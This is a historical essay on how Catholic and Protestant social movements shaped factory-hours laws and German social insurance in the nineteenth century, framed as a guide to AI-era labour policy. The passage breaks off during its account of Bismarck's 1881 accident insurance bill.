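# How religious social movements shaped policy responses to industrial automation, and what that predicts for AI

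## What did industrialization do to workers, and what did the churches want done about it?

Religious social movements are organised efforts by people acting as clergy or believers to change social conditions. Between the 1830s and the 1950s, Catholic and Protestant movements helped decide how Western countries protected industrial workers. They pressed for limits on factory hours, ran sickness funds, organised unions and founded parties that later governed. They also held back reform on some questions. Churches now make demands about artificial intelligence (AI) and work, and the earlier record offers some evidence on when such demands succeed.

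Nineteenth-century workers faced mechanization, the use of machines for tasks that people had done by hand. Automation, a word that became common only in the late 1940s, means the use of machines that also control their own operation, though economists often use the word for both.

### The handloom weavers

The handloom weavers of the British cotton industry are the standard example of workers who lost their living to machines. Cotton is spun into yarn and then woven into cloth, and inventors mechanized spinning first. Spinning 100 pounds of cotton took more than 50,000 hours of labour in the early 1700s and 300 hours by about 1795, according to *Learning from Ricardo and Thompson* (Acemoglu and Johnson, 2024). Hand spinners lost work, but the cheap yarn created more work for weavers. Many former spinners took up weaving, which a family could learn quickly and practise at home with little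 equipment. The years from about 1780 to 1800 became known as the weavers' golden age, when a weaver might earn 40 shillings for a four-day week.

Allen (2018), in *The hand-loom weaver and the power loom*, argues that the weavers' high earnings helped to end their prosperity, because they made each hour of labour saved worth more and so made it profitable to develop a machine that could replace the weavers. Acemoglu and Johnson's figures show what then happened to pay, in old pence (240 to the pound).

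| | Weekly pay of a handloom weaver | Handloom weavers | Power looms in Britain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1806 | 240 | 184,000 | very few |
| 1820 | 99 | 240,000 | 14,150 |
| Early 1830s | 75 (1830) | 200,000–250,000 | 100,000 (1833) |

Weavers' pay, adjusted for prices, fell by more than half between 1806 and 1820. An 1835 parliamentary committee calculated how much flour, oatmeal, potatoes or meat a weaver's weekly income would buy. The average across these foods fell from 281 pounds around 1800 to 103 pounds by the early 1820s.

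The power loom cannot account for all of the early fall in weavers' pay. At Bolton, near Manchester, piece rates for muslin were already falling after 1800, when factories had hardly any power looms, and in 1820 the factories still employed only about 11,000 weavers. Anyone could enter the trade, so the number of weavers kept rising as rates dropped, and the weavers had no means of holding rates up. Fewer than one man in ten could vote before 1832, and the government actively prevented workers from bargaining together. Acemoglu and Johnson treat this lack of power as critical to the outcome, along with the loom.

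Weavers stayed in their trade mostly because they had nowhere else to go, though some also disliked factory discipline. Cotton factories did not expand fast enough to absorb them until the 1820s, and machines had already taken over much of the spinning. Enclosure, the conversion of common land into private farms, had probably closed off a return to agriculture. Weavers who did change trades could create a surplus of workers in the new one. Linen weavers in Yorkshire, in a statement that *The Industrial Revolution* reprints, complained that the power loom had driven cotton and wool weavers into linen and "over-stocked the market with hands".

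### Wage labour and the social question

Most industrial workers had never been handloom weavers, and many owed their jobs to machines. Like the weavers, though, they depended on a wage at a time when older forms of protection were disappearing.

One of these was the guild, the association that governed a craft and limited who could compete for its work. Wilhelm Emmanuel von Ketteler, the Catholic bishop of Mainz, described the guilds as a kind of contract in his 1864 book *The Worker Question and Christianity* (excerpted in English as *A Catholic View of the Economy*). Workers supplied the labour that society needed, and society restricted competition so that they could make a living from it. He admitted that guilds had also protected laziness and high prices. The French revolutionaries abolished them in 1791, and other governments followed over the next decades.

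Country people had relied on other supports. When work was short, they could get food from a plot or common land, and in England the parish had to support its own poor, until Parliament in 1834 tried to limit help for the able-bodied to the workhouse. The church historian Erwin Iserloh points out in *Die soziale Aktivität der Katholiken im Übergang von caritativer Fürsorge zu Sozialreform* (1975) that large peasant and artisan families had also nursed the sick, cared for the old and looked after small children. People who moved to a factory town lost much of this support.

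A worker with none of these supports became destitute when the wages stopped, whether because of a new machine, a slump, an accident or old age. People at the time used "the social question" to mean the poverty, insecurity and unrest of industrial wage workers, and what should be done about them.

The churches mainly addressed this condition, and only sometimes the machines themselves. Franz Josef Buß, a Catholic professor who in 1837 gave the first speech on factory conditions in a German parliament, regarded industry as a possible way out of mass poverty. Ketteler told the German bishops in 1869 that no power on earth could stop the spread of mass production. Pope Leo XIII's 1891 letter on the condition of workers mentions the "discoveries of science" in its first paragraph, then moves on to property, wages and associations. The Dutch Calvinist leader Abraham Kuyper came closest to treating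 machinery as a problem in itself, largely in a footnote. He wrote there, also in 1891, that a machine that does the work of a hundred men leaves ninety-nine of them "breadless on the streets", but also that people commonly lay too much stress on the machine.

There is a good argument that the churches had identified the right problem. In *The impact of class coalitions, cleavage structures and church–state conflicts*, Manow and van Kersbergen (2006) trace the demand for modern social policy to the creation of a full labour market rather than to industry itself. They follow the economist Karl Polanyi, who held that labour is a "fictitious commodity" because nobody produces it for sale, and that a society that left labour entirely to supply and demand would destroy its workers.

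This limits what the history can show about AI. It records how churches responded to people living on insecure wages, so it is closely relevant where AI lowers pay or ends jobs. It is much less useful for deciding how to build or restrain the technology itself, because these writers said little about that.

Three kinds of policy came out of the argument:

- **Labour protection** is law that limits what employers may demand, for example on hours, child labour, safety and minimum pay.
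- **Social insurance** is compulsory insurance, which contributions largely pay for, against sickness, accident, old age or unemployment.
- **Corporatist institutions** are bodies in which organised employers and workers make economic rules together, usually with state backing.

The churches' proposals required different things from the state. A law limiting working hours costs the treasury little beyond inspectors' pay. Social insurance requires compulsory transfers of money, and corporatist bodies depend on a government's willingness to share its power to make rules. Christian writers who agreed on limiting hours could disagree sharply about social insurance.

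### Ketteler's move from charity to law

Ketteler's own views on this changed greatly over his career. In 1848, as a country priest and member of the Frankfurt National Assembly, Germany's first national parliament, he preached six Advent sermons on social questions in Mainz cathedral. According to Iserloh, he was still thinking of villages and small craftsmen, not factories. He criticized the rich severely and, following the medieval theologian Thomas Aquinas, taught that owners have a right to administer their goods but must treat the fruits as common to all in need. He said the slogan "property is theft" contained a terrible truth as well as a great lie. But his remedy was a change of heart. He told the congregation that if people practised Christian love for a single day, all social evils would vanish as if by magic.

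By 1864 Ketteler had studied the socialist Ferdinand Lassalle and written to him anonymously for advice. He took from Lassalle the "iron law of wages", the claim that competition holds pay close to bare subsistence. Ketteler called the result "the slave market of our liberal Europe". *The Socialism of to-day* quotes him as writing that freedom of contract, for a labourer without capital, is "merely freedom to die of hunger".

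Lassalle and Ketteler both wanted workers to own their workplaces through productive associations, cooperatives whose members would receive a share of the profits on top of their wages. Lassalle wanted the state to advance the capital. Ketteler replied that the state may tax people for common burdens, but may not take one person's property to improve another's position beyond bare necessity. He wanted Christians to give the money instead. He argued that the Church had its own tax system, with "free will and conscience" as the collectors, and that it had already paid for Europe's hospitals, schools and monasteries.

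The associations made little headway, and Ketteler changed his mind about the state. In a sermon of November 1865, which survives only in a listener's notes, he said that religion and morality alone would not solve the workers' question. In July 1869, in a speech near Offenbach, he endorsed trade unions on the English model and, where necessary, strikes. The report that he put before the German bishops that September contained nine demands for legislation. He wanted the state to:

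- ban the employment of young children in factories;
- limit the hours of the children who did work there;
- separate the sexes in workshops;
- close unhealthy premises;
- regulate working hours in general;
- guarantee Sunday rest;
- secure compensation for workers disabled through no fault of their own;
- protect workers' cooperatives in law;
- appoint factory inspectors.

Nearly all of this is labour protection. Only the demand for compensation points towards social insurance.

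His reasons were partly pastoral. He told the bishops that workers in such misery could not hear the Church, and that their conditions had to become human before anyone could think of making them Christian. Since nobody could overturn the industrial system, he wanted to soften it and give workers a share in its benefits.

The bishops did nothing visible with the report. The First Vatican Council occupied them, and then the Kulturkampf, the German government's campaign against the Catholic Church in the 1870s. Ketteler's biographer Fritz Vigener later complained that Catholic social policy had freed itself from charity only slowly and under outside pressure. The dates partly support him, since Lassalle's agitation preceded Ketteler's book and English unions preceded his speech. Yet Buß had asked in 1837 for shorter hours, a ban on night work for children, Sunday rest and accident protection.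 The ideas were available to German Catholics thirty years earlier, but Buß had no one to vote for them.

### *Rerum Novarum*

Rolf Weber, in an encyclopedia article on Bishop Ketteler, writes that Ketteler profoundly influenced Pope Leo XIII. On 15 May 1891, Leo issued *Rerum Novarum*, an encyclical, which is a teaching letter and among the most authoritative papal documents. Scholars usually date Catholic social teaching, popes' and bishops' doctrine on the economy, from *Rerum Novarum*.

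In *Rerum Novarum*, Leo XIII wrote that workers had lost the protection of the guilds, that nothing had replaced it, and that they now stood "isolated and helpless" before employers. Before proposing a remedy, he argued against socialism. If a worker saves his wages and buys land, he reasoned, the land is his wages in another form, so common ownership would rob the worker first. Leo also argued that the family is older than the state and that a father needs property to provide for his children. He considered inequality natural but rejected the idea that classes are naturally at war, because "capital cannot do without labor, nor labor without capital".

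He rejected the liberal view that any wage is just if both sides have agreed to it. Labour, he wrote, is personal, because a man's strength belongs to him, and necessary, because he cannot live without what it earns. If it were only personal, a worker could accept any wage, or none. But staying alive is a duty, and the poor can do so only by working for pay. Justice therefore requires a wage that is at least enough "to support a frugal and well-behaved wage-earner". He left slightly open whether this minimum had to support a family too. That sentence mentions only the wage-earner, but the next paragraph describes pay that would let a worker keep his wife and children in comfort, save and become an owner. Later Catholic teaching made the family wage explicit.

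The encyclical is fairly concrete about labour protection. Leo XIII wanted working hours to be proportionate to workers' strength, with shorter hours for miners. He also wanted rest on Sundays and no children in factories until their bodies and minds had developed. He thought women were "by nature fitted for home-work", a view that made excluding them from some jobs look like protection.

He wrote that when a class suffers harm that nothing else can prevent, "the public authority must step in", but that the law must go no further "than is required for the remedy of the evil". This is the principle of subsidiarity, which holds that a larger body, such as the state, should not take over what smaller bodies can do, but should help them when they cannot. The encyclical does not use the word. Pope Pius XI formulated the principle in 1931 in *Quadragesimo Anno*, which also proposed vocational bodies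 that would join employers and workers.

The smaller bodies Leo XIII had most in mind were workers' associations, with or without employers as members. He preferred that these associations, or special boards, deal with pay, hours and factory hygiene rather than have the state regulate them directly, and this preference left an opening for corporatist institutions. The associations would also keep funds for accident, sickness and old age. Social insurance covers the same risks, but the cover he proposed was voluntary and came from within the association. He criticised people who wanted state relief to replace charity, and he warned against taxes heavy enough to exhaust a worker's savings.

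The Catholic Church was also competing for workers' loyalty. Leo XIII suspected that many existing unions had secret leaders hostile to Christianity, and he told Catholic workers to form their own.

### Kuyper and the Protestant churches

The nearest Protestant equivalent to *Rerum Novarum* came six months later, in Kuyper's opening address to the first Christian Social Congress, which met in Amsterdam on 9 November 1891. Kuyper led the Antirevolutionary Party, the Calvinist party of the Netherlands, and would later be prime minister. He had already taken a radical view of factory work in an 1870 essay, *The Factory Workers*. In the address, published in English as *Christianity and the Class Struggle* (1950), he admitted to his fellow Protestants, "to our shame", that Catholics were far ahead of them in studying the social question, and he said that the pope's letter gave principles common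 to all Christians. *Herman Bavinck's Contribution to Christian Social Consciousness* places the congress beside *Rerum Novarum* in a year it considers a high point for Christian social thought.

Kuyper also blamed an individualism that had dissolved the old corporate bodies and left workers to compete alone, though he traced it more insistently to the French Revolution. He too held that only God owns anything absolutely and that human owners are stewards, and he rejected Social Democracy. His tone was the more radical of the two. He said that anyone who expected greater piety or kinder charity to cure the trouble had seen only a religious or philanthropic question. In his view, the social question existed only for people prepared to undertake an "architectonic critique" of society, that is, to criticise its structure and want a different one. He even said that improvement lay "along the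 socialistic path", provided that "socialistic" meant only that a nation is a community and not a heap of individuals.

The two men differed on the theory of the state. In a newer translation of Kuyper's address, *State and society each has its own sphere* (2017), state and society each has "its own sovereignty". Subsidiarity arranges bodies from small to large, and a larger one may help when a smaller one fails. Kuyper's spheres stand side by side under God, and the government acts when one trespasses on another, for instance when the stronger party in industry overpowers the weaker. The government then owes the weaker party justice, but whether it should also give money is a separate question.

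Kuyper therefore argued that the Netherlands, which had a commercial code, should also have a labour code, and that workers should have the legal means to organise and defend their rights. But he advised the country to "always limit the material assistance of the state to an absolute minimum", because he thought more would sap the working class's own energy. He also insisted that a worker who was sick, injured or old must still be able to eat, but he did not explain who would pay.

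Among other Protestants, what a church wanted depended largely on its relationship with the state. The Lutheran churches of Scandinavia and much of Germany were established churches with close ties to government. Manow and van Kersbergen find that they never questioned the central state's lead in social policy and education, and often welcomed it. A church that was already part of the state gave up little when officials took over the care of the poor, whereas Catholic bishops, or Calvinists who ran their own schools and poor relief, stood to lose an entire area of their work.

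Baptists, Methodists and other free churches had organised themselves independently of the state, and many of their members distrusted its reach. They trusted more in self-help, mutual aid within the congregation and charity. Van Kersbergen and Manow's *Religion, Class Coalitions, and Welfare States* (2009) concludes that Reformed Protestantism, in which it includes both Calvinists and free churches, "substantially delayed and restricted modern social policy".

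That verdict needs qualifying. Kuyper was staunchly Reformed, yet he wanted labour law; he objected to the use of public money. In the United States, the Social Gospel writers, many of them from free-church denominations, treated social reform as a Christian duty. Doctrine also did not determine what governments did. Manow and van Kersbergen themselves warn against giving religious ideas too much weight. They point out that in France and Italy, both Catholic countries, liberals hostile to the Church passed much of the early social legislation, partly to take control of welfare away from the Church.

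## Did religious campaigners win factory laws and shorter hours?

Religious campaigners sought limits on working hours earlier than most other protections for industrial workers. They helped win such laws in Britain, Germany and the Netherlands, but in each country they depended on allies and on events outside their control.

### The Ten Hours campaign in Britain

Parliament began regulating cotton mills before there was a mass campaign. An Act of 1819 banned children under nine from working in the mills and limited those from nine to sixteen to twelve hours a day. It left enforcement to local magistrates, who could inspect a mill only if two witnesses had sworn that the owner was breaking the law, and by 1825 there had been two prosecutions.

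The larger campaign began in Yorkshire in 1830. John Wood, a Bradford worsted spinner with about 500 employees, persuaded Richard Oastler, a Tory land agent from a Methodist family, to look into conditions in the mills. Oastler then wrote an open letter to the *Leeds Mercury* claiming that Bradford's mill children were worse off than slaves on sugar plantations. He was an abolitionist, and his readers were already petitioning against colonial slavery.

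Textile workers in Yorkshire and Lancashire had their own Short Time Committees, which wanted a ten-hour day for children. Many members hoped that the limit would shorten the adult day too, because a mill could hardly run without its young workers. They objected to the machinery as well as the hours. Witnesses had told an earlier parliamentary inquiry that few mill workers were over forty, and that they themselves expected to stop at that age because of "the pace of the mill".

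In June 1831 a group of Huddersfield workers visited Oastler at his home, and they agreed to campaign together despite their differences over politics and religion. Many of the workers were Radicals who wanted the vote, while Oastler opposed parliamentary reform. But the workers had committees and could fill a public meeting, and the Tory evangelicals (Protestants who stressed personal conversion and active good works) had friends in Parliament. Both groups also opposed the mill owners, many of whom were Liberals.

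Michael Sadler, a Tory MP and an evangelical Anglican, introduced the committees' bill in 1832. It would have covered all textile mills, banned work by children under nine and limited everyone under eighteen to ten hours a day, with eight on Saturday. The Commons sent it to a select committee, which Sadler chaired. He called workers and doctors to describe the beatings, deformities and exhaustion of factory children, but Parliament dissolved before the mill owners could present their side. Sadler then lost his election at Leeds. The movement sent George Stringer Bull, a Bradford curate and former missionary, to London to find a new leader in the Commons. Bull recruited Lord Ashley, another evangelical Tory and later Earl of Shaftesbury.

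The Whig government responded with its own inquiry. The commissioners agreed that children needed protection, but objected that the ten-hour bill used children's protection to restrict adult labour. The government's Act of 1833 therefore gave younger children a shorter day than Sadler had asked for and teenagers a longer one. Owners could employ children in relays and keep adults at work for twelve hours or more. The Act also provided for four factory inspectors with the right to enter mills, which made it the first of these laws that anyone could really enforce.

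| Act | Children | Teenagers (13–17) and women |
|---|---|---|
| 1833 | None under 9 in most textile mills; 48 hours a week up to age 12 | 69 hours a week for teenagers; no limit for women |
| 1844 | None under 8; usually 6½ hours a day up to age 12 | 12 hours a day, for women as well as teenagers |
| 1847 | No change | 10 hours a day from May 1848 |
| 1850 | No change | 10½ hours on weekdays and 7½ on Saturday, within fixed times |

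Religious rivalry caused one of the delays. In 1843 the government proposed schools for factory children that the Church of England would in effect have controlled. Nonconformists (Protestants outside the established church), including Methodists, petitioned against the plan in such numbers that ministers withdrew the whole bill, including its limits on working hours. Ministers brought back the factory clauses in 1844. The Commons voted for Ashley's ten-hour limit and reversed itself only after Sir Robert Peel, the Conservative prime minister, threatened to resign.

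Ashley gave up his seat in 1846, having changed his mind about the Corn Laws, the duties that kept grain prices high. John Fielden, a cotton manufacturer and Radical MP, took over the bill. Fielden had grown up a Quaker and belonged to a Unitarian congregation with Methodist roots. He lost 203 to 193 that year and won 151 to 88 in 1847. Between the two votes, Peel's repeal of the Corn Laws split the Conservatives and left many landowners with a grudge against the manufacturers who had demanded it. Trade also slumped, so many mills were already running reduced hours and their owners found it harder to argue that a ten-hour day would ruin them.

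Some owners evaded the new Act by employing women and teenagers in relays. The Act of 1850 stopped this by fixing the times of day between which they could work, in exchange for an extra half-hour of work on weekdays. Ashley accepted the compromise, but Oastler's wing of the movement considered it a betrayal.

### The religious case against ten hours

John Bright, a Quaker who owned cotton mills in Rochdale, was among the bill's best-known opponents. He accepted that the law should protect children and even that adult hours were too long, but he thought employers and workers should shorten them by agreement. He argued that a law cutting the working day by a sixth would reduce production and therefore wages, and would lose business to foreign competitors. He considered the Corn Laws a greater cause of workers' poverty, since they raised the price of bread and closed off markets for British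 cloth. He also accused Ashley of overlooking the farm labourers of Dorset, where Ashley's family held land.

The economist Nassau Senior had supplied a calculation for this side in 1837. He imagined a mill with £100,000 of capital that worked eleven and a half hours a day and produced £115,000 of goods a year. Each of the 23 half-hours in the day therefore accounted for £5,000 of the yearly total. Twenty of them replaced the capital, one paid for wear and tear, and the last two earned the owner's £10,000 profit. By this calculation, a mill that closed an hour earlier would make no profit. Senior wrongly treated all the costs as fixed. A mill that runs for less time also uses less cotton, and rested workers may produce more in an hour. The disasters opponents predicted did not follow the Act, and from the 1860s Parliament extended factory law to other industries with much less argument.

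Free trade was a religious cause too. In 1841 more than 600 ministers, most of them Nonconformists, met in Manchester to condemn the Corn Laws as an offence against the poor. Quakers and Methodists worked on both sides of the factory question, so piety alone did not determine a person's view of the Ten Hours bill. Ashley and Bright both claimed to be defending the poor but disagreed over whether the state or the market was more likely to help them.

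Religious campaigners gave voteless workers national leaders, access to Parliament and a moral argument that reached people outside the mill towns. They did not originate the demand for ten hours, which the workers' committees already shared, or supply the deciding votes in 1847, when the Conservative split mattered more. Other reformers might eventually have carried a similar law, but the weak Acts before 1830 suggest that it would have taken longer.

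### Did Methodism calm workers or train them?

Methodism grew rapidly in the same industrial districts, and historians have disagreed for over a century about its effect on workers' politics. The French historian Élie Halévy argued in the early 1900s that it helped spare England a revolution by giving the working and lower middle classes discipline and a religious outlet.

In *The Making of the English Working Class* (1963), the Marxist historian E. P. Thompson agreed that Methodism taught obedience, and thought employers supported Sunday schools partly for that reason. But he considered the Methodists too few to have prevented a revolution, according to Jane Takes On History's *Workers Unite* (2020). They had roughly 150,000 members in 1811, in a population of about ten million in England and Wales, though many more people attended their services. Thompson also thought that Methodism had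 indirectly made working people more confident and better able to organise. Walsh (2016), in *'The Bane of Industry'?*, observes that Thompson's chapter has nevertheless led countless students to see Methodism mainly as a means of teaching workers to keep factory time.

Methodism may have trained union organisers, since its laymen preached, ran weekly classes and collected small subscriptions, and a union needed people who could do all three. *Methodism and the English Labour Movement 1800-1906* finds that trade unions, the co-operative movement, Chartism (the mass campaign for the vote) and the Labour Party used Methodist principles of organisation. George Loveless, a Methodist lay preacher, led the Dorset farm labourers who were transported to Australia in 1834 after forming a union. The Primitive Methodists, a more working-class branch that had left the main body, taught poor children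 to read and write. Some of their preachers went to prison for sympathising with strikers, according to Christian History Institute's *Eating bread with widows and orphans*.

Much of the disagreement disappears once national leaders and local chapels are considered separately. The Wesleyan leaders, who ran the largest branch, disliked political agitation and disciplined members who took part in it, but they could not stop miners and weavers from using in a union what they had learned in chapel. Whether revivals followed political defeats or grew alongside radicalism is harder to settle. Thompson suspected that workers turned to revivals for consolation after political defeats. Eric Hobsbawm, a fellow Marxist, thought that Methodism and radicalism had tended to advance together. If Thompson was right, religion absorbed energy that might have gone into protest. Hobsbawm's pattern could reflect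 religious influence, but a common cause, such as the upheaval of industrial life, would explain it equally well. Lists of Methodist union leaders are not good evidence of influence either, because a capable organiser in a mining village with little besides a chapel probably belonged to it, whatever its effect on him.

### The Centre Party and the German law of 1891

In Germany, Catholics pursued factory law through the Centre Party, founded in 1870 to defend the Church. The party drew votes from farmers, small tradesmen, workers and employers. It had to reconcile their interests internally before it could take a position (Horstmann 1983, *Die Wirtschaftspolitik des Zentrums und die handelspolitische Revision in den späten siebziger Jahren*).

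Count Ferdinand von Galen, a Centre deputy and nephew of Bishop Ketteler, introduced the party's first major motion on social policy in the Reichstag, the national parliament, in March 1877. He asked for Sunday rest, a ban on factory work for children under fourteen, limits on women's factory work and industrial courts with elected workers' representatives. He also wanted to protect craftsmen by restricting the freedom to set up in a trade, which reflected the older Catholic attachment to guilds. Conservatives and Social Democrats had both already proposed a ban on Sunday work in 1869. Galen's motion led to no law, but it committed a large party to factory legislation, and the Centre kept returning to the subject for the next fourteen years.

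Chancellor Otto von Bismarck was the main obstacle. Ayaß (2002), in *Bismarck und der Arbeiterschutz*, reconstructs his views from his pencil notes in the margins of government files. In July 1877 a factory inspector visited two paper mills on Bismarck's estate and reported an uncovered circular saw, unguarded machinery and a risk of explosion. Bismarck wrote on the inspector's letter, "Where is danger ever excluded?" He expected inspectors to be either corrupt or overzealous. He regarded limits on hours as an attack on the worker's freedom to earn, and repeatedly asked who would make up the lost wages. These notes mention the income of workers' families far more often than the competitiveness of industry. Although Bismarck would not let inspectors prevent injuries, he created compulsory social insurance in the 1880s, which compensated injured workers.

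The Reichstag made factory inspection compulsory throughout Germany in 1878, against Bismarck's wishes. It also nearly banned Sunday work. Deputies approved the ban by 123 to 117 at second reading, then removed it by 132 to 131 at third reading. Four of the twelve Social Democrats were absent without excuse that day, and a fifth was in prison.

In 1885 a Reichstag committee backed a Centre Party motion for Sunday rest by 15 votes to 9, as the priest and Centre deputy Franz Hitze recorded in *Schutz dem Arbeiter!* (1890). Bismarck spoke against it five times in one sitting, claiming that a ban would cost workers 14 per cent of their annual wages, a figure true only of those who worked every Sunday. He obtained an official inquiry instead, which took two years and on balance supported the opponents of Sunday work. In 1887 the Reichstag voted almost unanimously to end factory work for schoolchildren,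 ban night work for women and give married women a ten-hour day. In March 1888 it passed the Sunday work ban by a large majority. On Bismarck's instructions the Bundesrat, the chamber of the state governments, rejected both bills in November 1888.

In his book, Hitze attributes the Sunday bill to himself and his Centre colleague Ernst Lieber, but Ayaß found that Theodor Lohmann, a Protestant social reformer in Bismarck's own administration, secretly drafted the text. Lohmann had it delivered in plain envelopes to the hotels of two deputies, one a National Liberal and the other a devout Protestant Conservative. By then, support for Sunday rest extended well beyond the Catholic party.

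The new emperor, Wilhelm II, ended the deadlock. He wanted a reputation as the workers' emperor, and in February 1890 he announced a revision of factory law that Bismarck refused to countersign. Bismarck fell from office in March, partly over this dispute. The law of 1 June 1891, which the official gazette printed as *Gesetz, betreffend Abänderung der Gewerbeordnung*, contained much of what the Reichstag had already voted for:

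- Workers in factories, mines and building had at least 24 hours' rest on Sundays and holidays, with exceptions for urgent or continuous work.
- Children could not work in factories before the age of thirteen, or before they had finished compulsory schooling.
- Women could work no more than eleven hours a day, and not between 8:30 in the evening and 5:30 in the morning.
- New mothers had to stay off work for four weeks, and for six unless a doctor approved an earlier return.

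The churches' influence shows in provisions that barred employers from keeping young workers from confirmation or communion classes, and that required local authorities to take account of church services when setting Sunday shop hours. The campaigners failed to win a general limit on adult men's hours. The Centre had wanted an eleven-hour day for all factory workers, and the Social Democrats a ten-hour day in every trade, but no other party supported a general limit. Men's hours were still set by private agreement in most trades.

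The Centre kept raising factory protection in the Reichstag and helped build the majorities for it in 1887 and 1888, but those majorities were so large that its votes were not decisive. Ayaß attributes Germany's lag in factory protection directly to Bismarck. After he left office, a factory protection law would very probably have passed even without the Centre. Religious supporters can claim more of the credit for Sunday rest, which both the Centre and Protestant Conservatives had championed.

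### The Dutch eight-hour law of 1919

In the Netherlands, religious parties wrote the law themselves. A coalition of Catholics and Calvinists passed the first general labour act in 1889, which limited women and young people to eleven hours of work a day. In 1918, in the first elections in which all adult men could vote, the Catholics won 30 of the 100 seats in the lower house and became the largest party in parliament. Charles Ruijs de Beerenbrouck became the country's first Catholic prime minister, leading a cabinet of religious parties. He put Piet Aalberse, a lawyer from the Catholic social movement, in charge of a new ministry of labour.

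Aalberse's Labour Act of 1919 limited work in factories and workshops to eight hours a day and 45 hours a week, for men as well as women. It also banned most Sunday work and raised the minimum working age to fourteen. Neither the British Act of 1847 nor the German law of 1891 had set a general limit for adult men.

Socialists had campaigned for the eight-hour day since about 1890, long before the Catholic party adopted it. In November 1918, as revolution spread through Germany, the Dutch socialist leader Pieter Jelles Troelstra declared that the workers were about to take power. No revolution followed, partly because Catholic and Protestant organisations rallied large crowds behind the government. But the scare made ministers eager to show they could deliver reform. Germany and France introduced the eight-hour day within months of the armistice, and the new International Labour Organization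 adopted it as a standard in 1919.

Aalberse and his party therefore supplied the bill and a large share of the votes for a demand that others had made popular. The Catholic social movement had prepared him for the task, and he needed little persuading. But socialists held 22 seats and would have supported an eight-hour law from any government, so the Netherlands would probably have had one by about 1920 anyway. Once the fear of revolution had passed and trade had declined, the religious parties were less committed to exactly eight hours. In 1922 Aalberse himself raised the limits to eight and a half hours a day and 48 hours a week.

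## How did Catholics and Protestants shape German social insurance?

Bismarck made Germany the first country with national compulsory insurance for workers, even as he blocked factory inspection and Sunday rest. Between 1883 and 1889 the Reichstag passed three laws, covering sickness, accidents, and disability and old age. Most parties accepted compulsory insurance but argued over whether the central government should run it and help pay for it. For most of the decade, Bismarck could not settle those questions without the Catholic Centre Party.

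### How the three laws worked

| | Sickness (1883) | Accident (1884) | Disability and old age (1889) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who was covered | Manual workers outside farming | At first, workers in factories, mines and other dangerous trades | Nearly all wage earners over 16, and salaried staff earning up to 2,000 marks a year |
| Who paid | Workers two-thirds, employers one-third | Employers | Workers and employers equally, with a state subsidy |
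| Who ran it | Local, factory, guild, miners' and voluntary funds | Employers' associations, organised by industry | 31 regional institutions |
| What it paid | Treatment, medicine and at least half the local wage for up to 13 weeks | From the 14th week, up to two-thirds of earnings; pensions for widows and children | A disability pension after 5 years of contributions; an old-age pension at 70 after 30 years |

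*Bismarck's Welfare State and the Socialists* (Kersting 2025) calculates from a census of firms that about 35 per cent of manual workers already belonged to a sickness fund before 1883. The 1883 law kept the existing funds and made membership compulsory. Local authorities had to provide cover for workers who had no fund to join. Workers held about two-thirds of the votes in the new local funds, in line with their share of the contributions.

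The accident law replaced a system of lawsuits. Under a law of 1871, an injured factory worker usually had to prove that the employer or a supervisor was at fault. From 1884 the worker received compensation whoever was to blame, and employers paid all the contributions. But the employers' associations were responsible only for injuries that lasted more than 13 weeks. Shorter cases fell mainly on the sickness funds, which workers largely paid for.

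The third law reached far more people, including farm labourers and servants. According to a German trade-union chronicle, *Gesetz über die Invaliditäts- und Altersversicherung vom 22. Juni 1889*, workers qualified for a disability pension if they could no longer earn a third of what healthy people with similar training earned in the same area. The government added 50 marks a year to each pension. Bismarck spoke of pensions worth between 115 and 200 marks a year, when an industrial worker earned roughly 700, so a pensioner still needed savings or family support.

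### Bismarck's aims and the Kulturkampf

Bismarck said openly that he wanted to draw workers away from the Social Democrats. In 1878 he had persuaded the Reichstag to ban most of their organisations, but the ban could not win workers over, and he meant insurance to do that. In his last major speech on insurance, in May 1889 (reprinted in *Die Reichstagssession von 1888–89*), he said he had lived in France long enough to know that even people with a tiny state annuity took an interest in the state's survival. He thought 700,000 small pensioners would take the same interest in the survival of the German state.

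Bismarck also had a constitutional aim. The German Empire was a federation of states, founded only in 1871, and most people dealt more with their own state's officials than with imperial ones. Iida (2020), in *Keine Bundesstaatlichkeit im Bundesstaat*, argues that Bismarck cared less about nationalising insurance than about strengthening the Empire. He therefore wanted an imperial insurance office with a monopoly, and a subsidy that workers would recognise as imperial money.

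Catholics had recent reasons to be wary of this plan. In the Kulturkampf of the 1870s, Bismarck and his Liberal allies had tried to bring the Catholic Church under state control. The Empire banned the Jesuits in 1872. Prussia, by far the largest state, took school inspection away from the clergy, claimed a veto over the appointment of priests and dissolved most religious orders. Several bishops went to prison or into exile, and by the end of the decade about a quarter of Prussia's Catholic parishes had no priest. Bismarck began to retreat after Leo XIII became pope in 1878, but Prussia repealed the laws gradually, and the last major concessions came in 1887. The three insurance laws therefore overlapped with the negotiations to end the conflict.

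The persecution made the Centre stronger. According to an encyclopedia article, *Center Party*, 85 per cent of Catholics supported the party during the Kulturkampf, against 55 per cent in 1912. Manow and van Kersbergen argue that parties defending religion formed only in countries where church and state fought such bitter conflicts in the late nineteenth century. Häge (2019), in *Political conflict in Bismarck's Germany*, found that a single division between liberals and conservatives explained most of the pattern in the Reichstag's recorded votes before the Centre arrived, but that there were two lines of conflict afterwards. Bismarck could no longer count on building a majority simply by moving towards one side.

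The Centre had also been federalist from the start. Some of its founders had voted against the constitution of the North German Confederation, the Empire's predecessor, because it guaranteed religious freedom less strongly than Prussia's and did not separate central from state powers clearly enough (The Josias, *A Catholic Political Party in Wilhelmine Germany*, 2014). Ludwig Windthorst, the lawyer who led the party, had fought the Kulturkampf partly on the grounds that it breached the Prussian constitution. These men had spent ten years resisting the kind of power that a central office with its own money would have.

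### How the accident bill changed

Bismarck took up accident insurance first. Louis Baare, who ran a steel company in Bochum, had proposed it as a replacement for the lawsuits, and the government put a bill before the Reichstag in early 1881. The bill provided for a single imperial office, with most of the money coming from employers and the imperial treasury.

At the previous election, the two conservative parties had won 116 of the 397 seats, the two main liberal parties 123 and the Centre 94, so neither the conservatives nor the liberals had a majority. Most deputies accepted compulsory insurance, but Liberals and Centre deputies objected to the imperial office and the subsidy, which they thought would make the central government too powerful. They removed the subsidy and replaced the imperial office with a separate one for each state. On 4 June, The Spectator, a British weekly, reported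 that the bill had been "virtually rejected". Later that month, the Bundesrat refused the amended version at Bismarck's instigation.

The state governments did not much want the offices the Reichstag had tried to give them. Iida found that Bavaria expected high administrative costs and new attacks on its separate status, while Württemberg feared that the states would have to fund the subsidy themselves. Both preferred an imperial office. The Centre was therefore more federalist on this question than some of the states, which suggests that it mainly worried about Bismarck's power.

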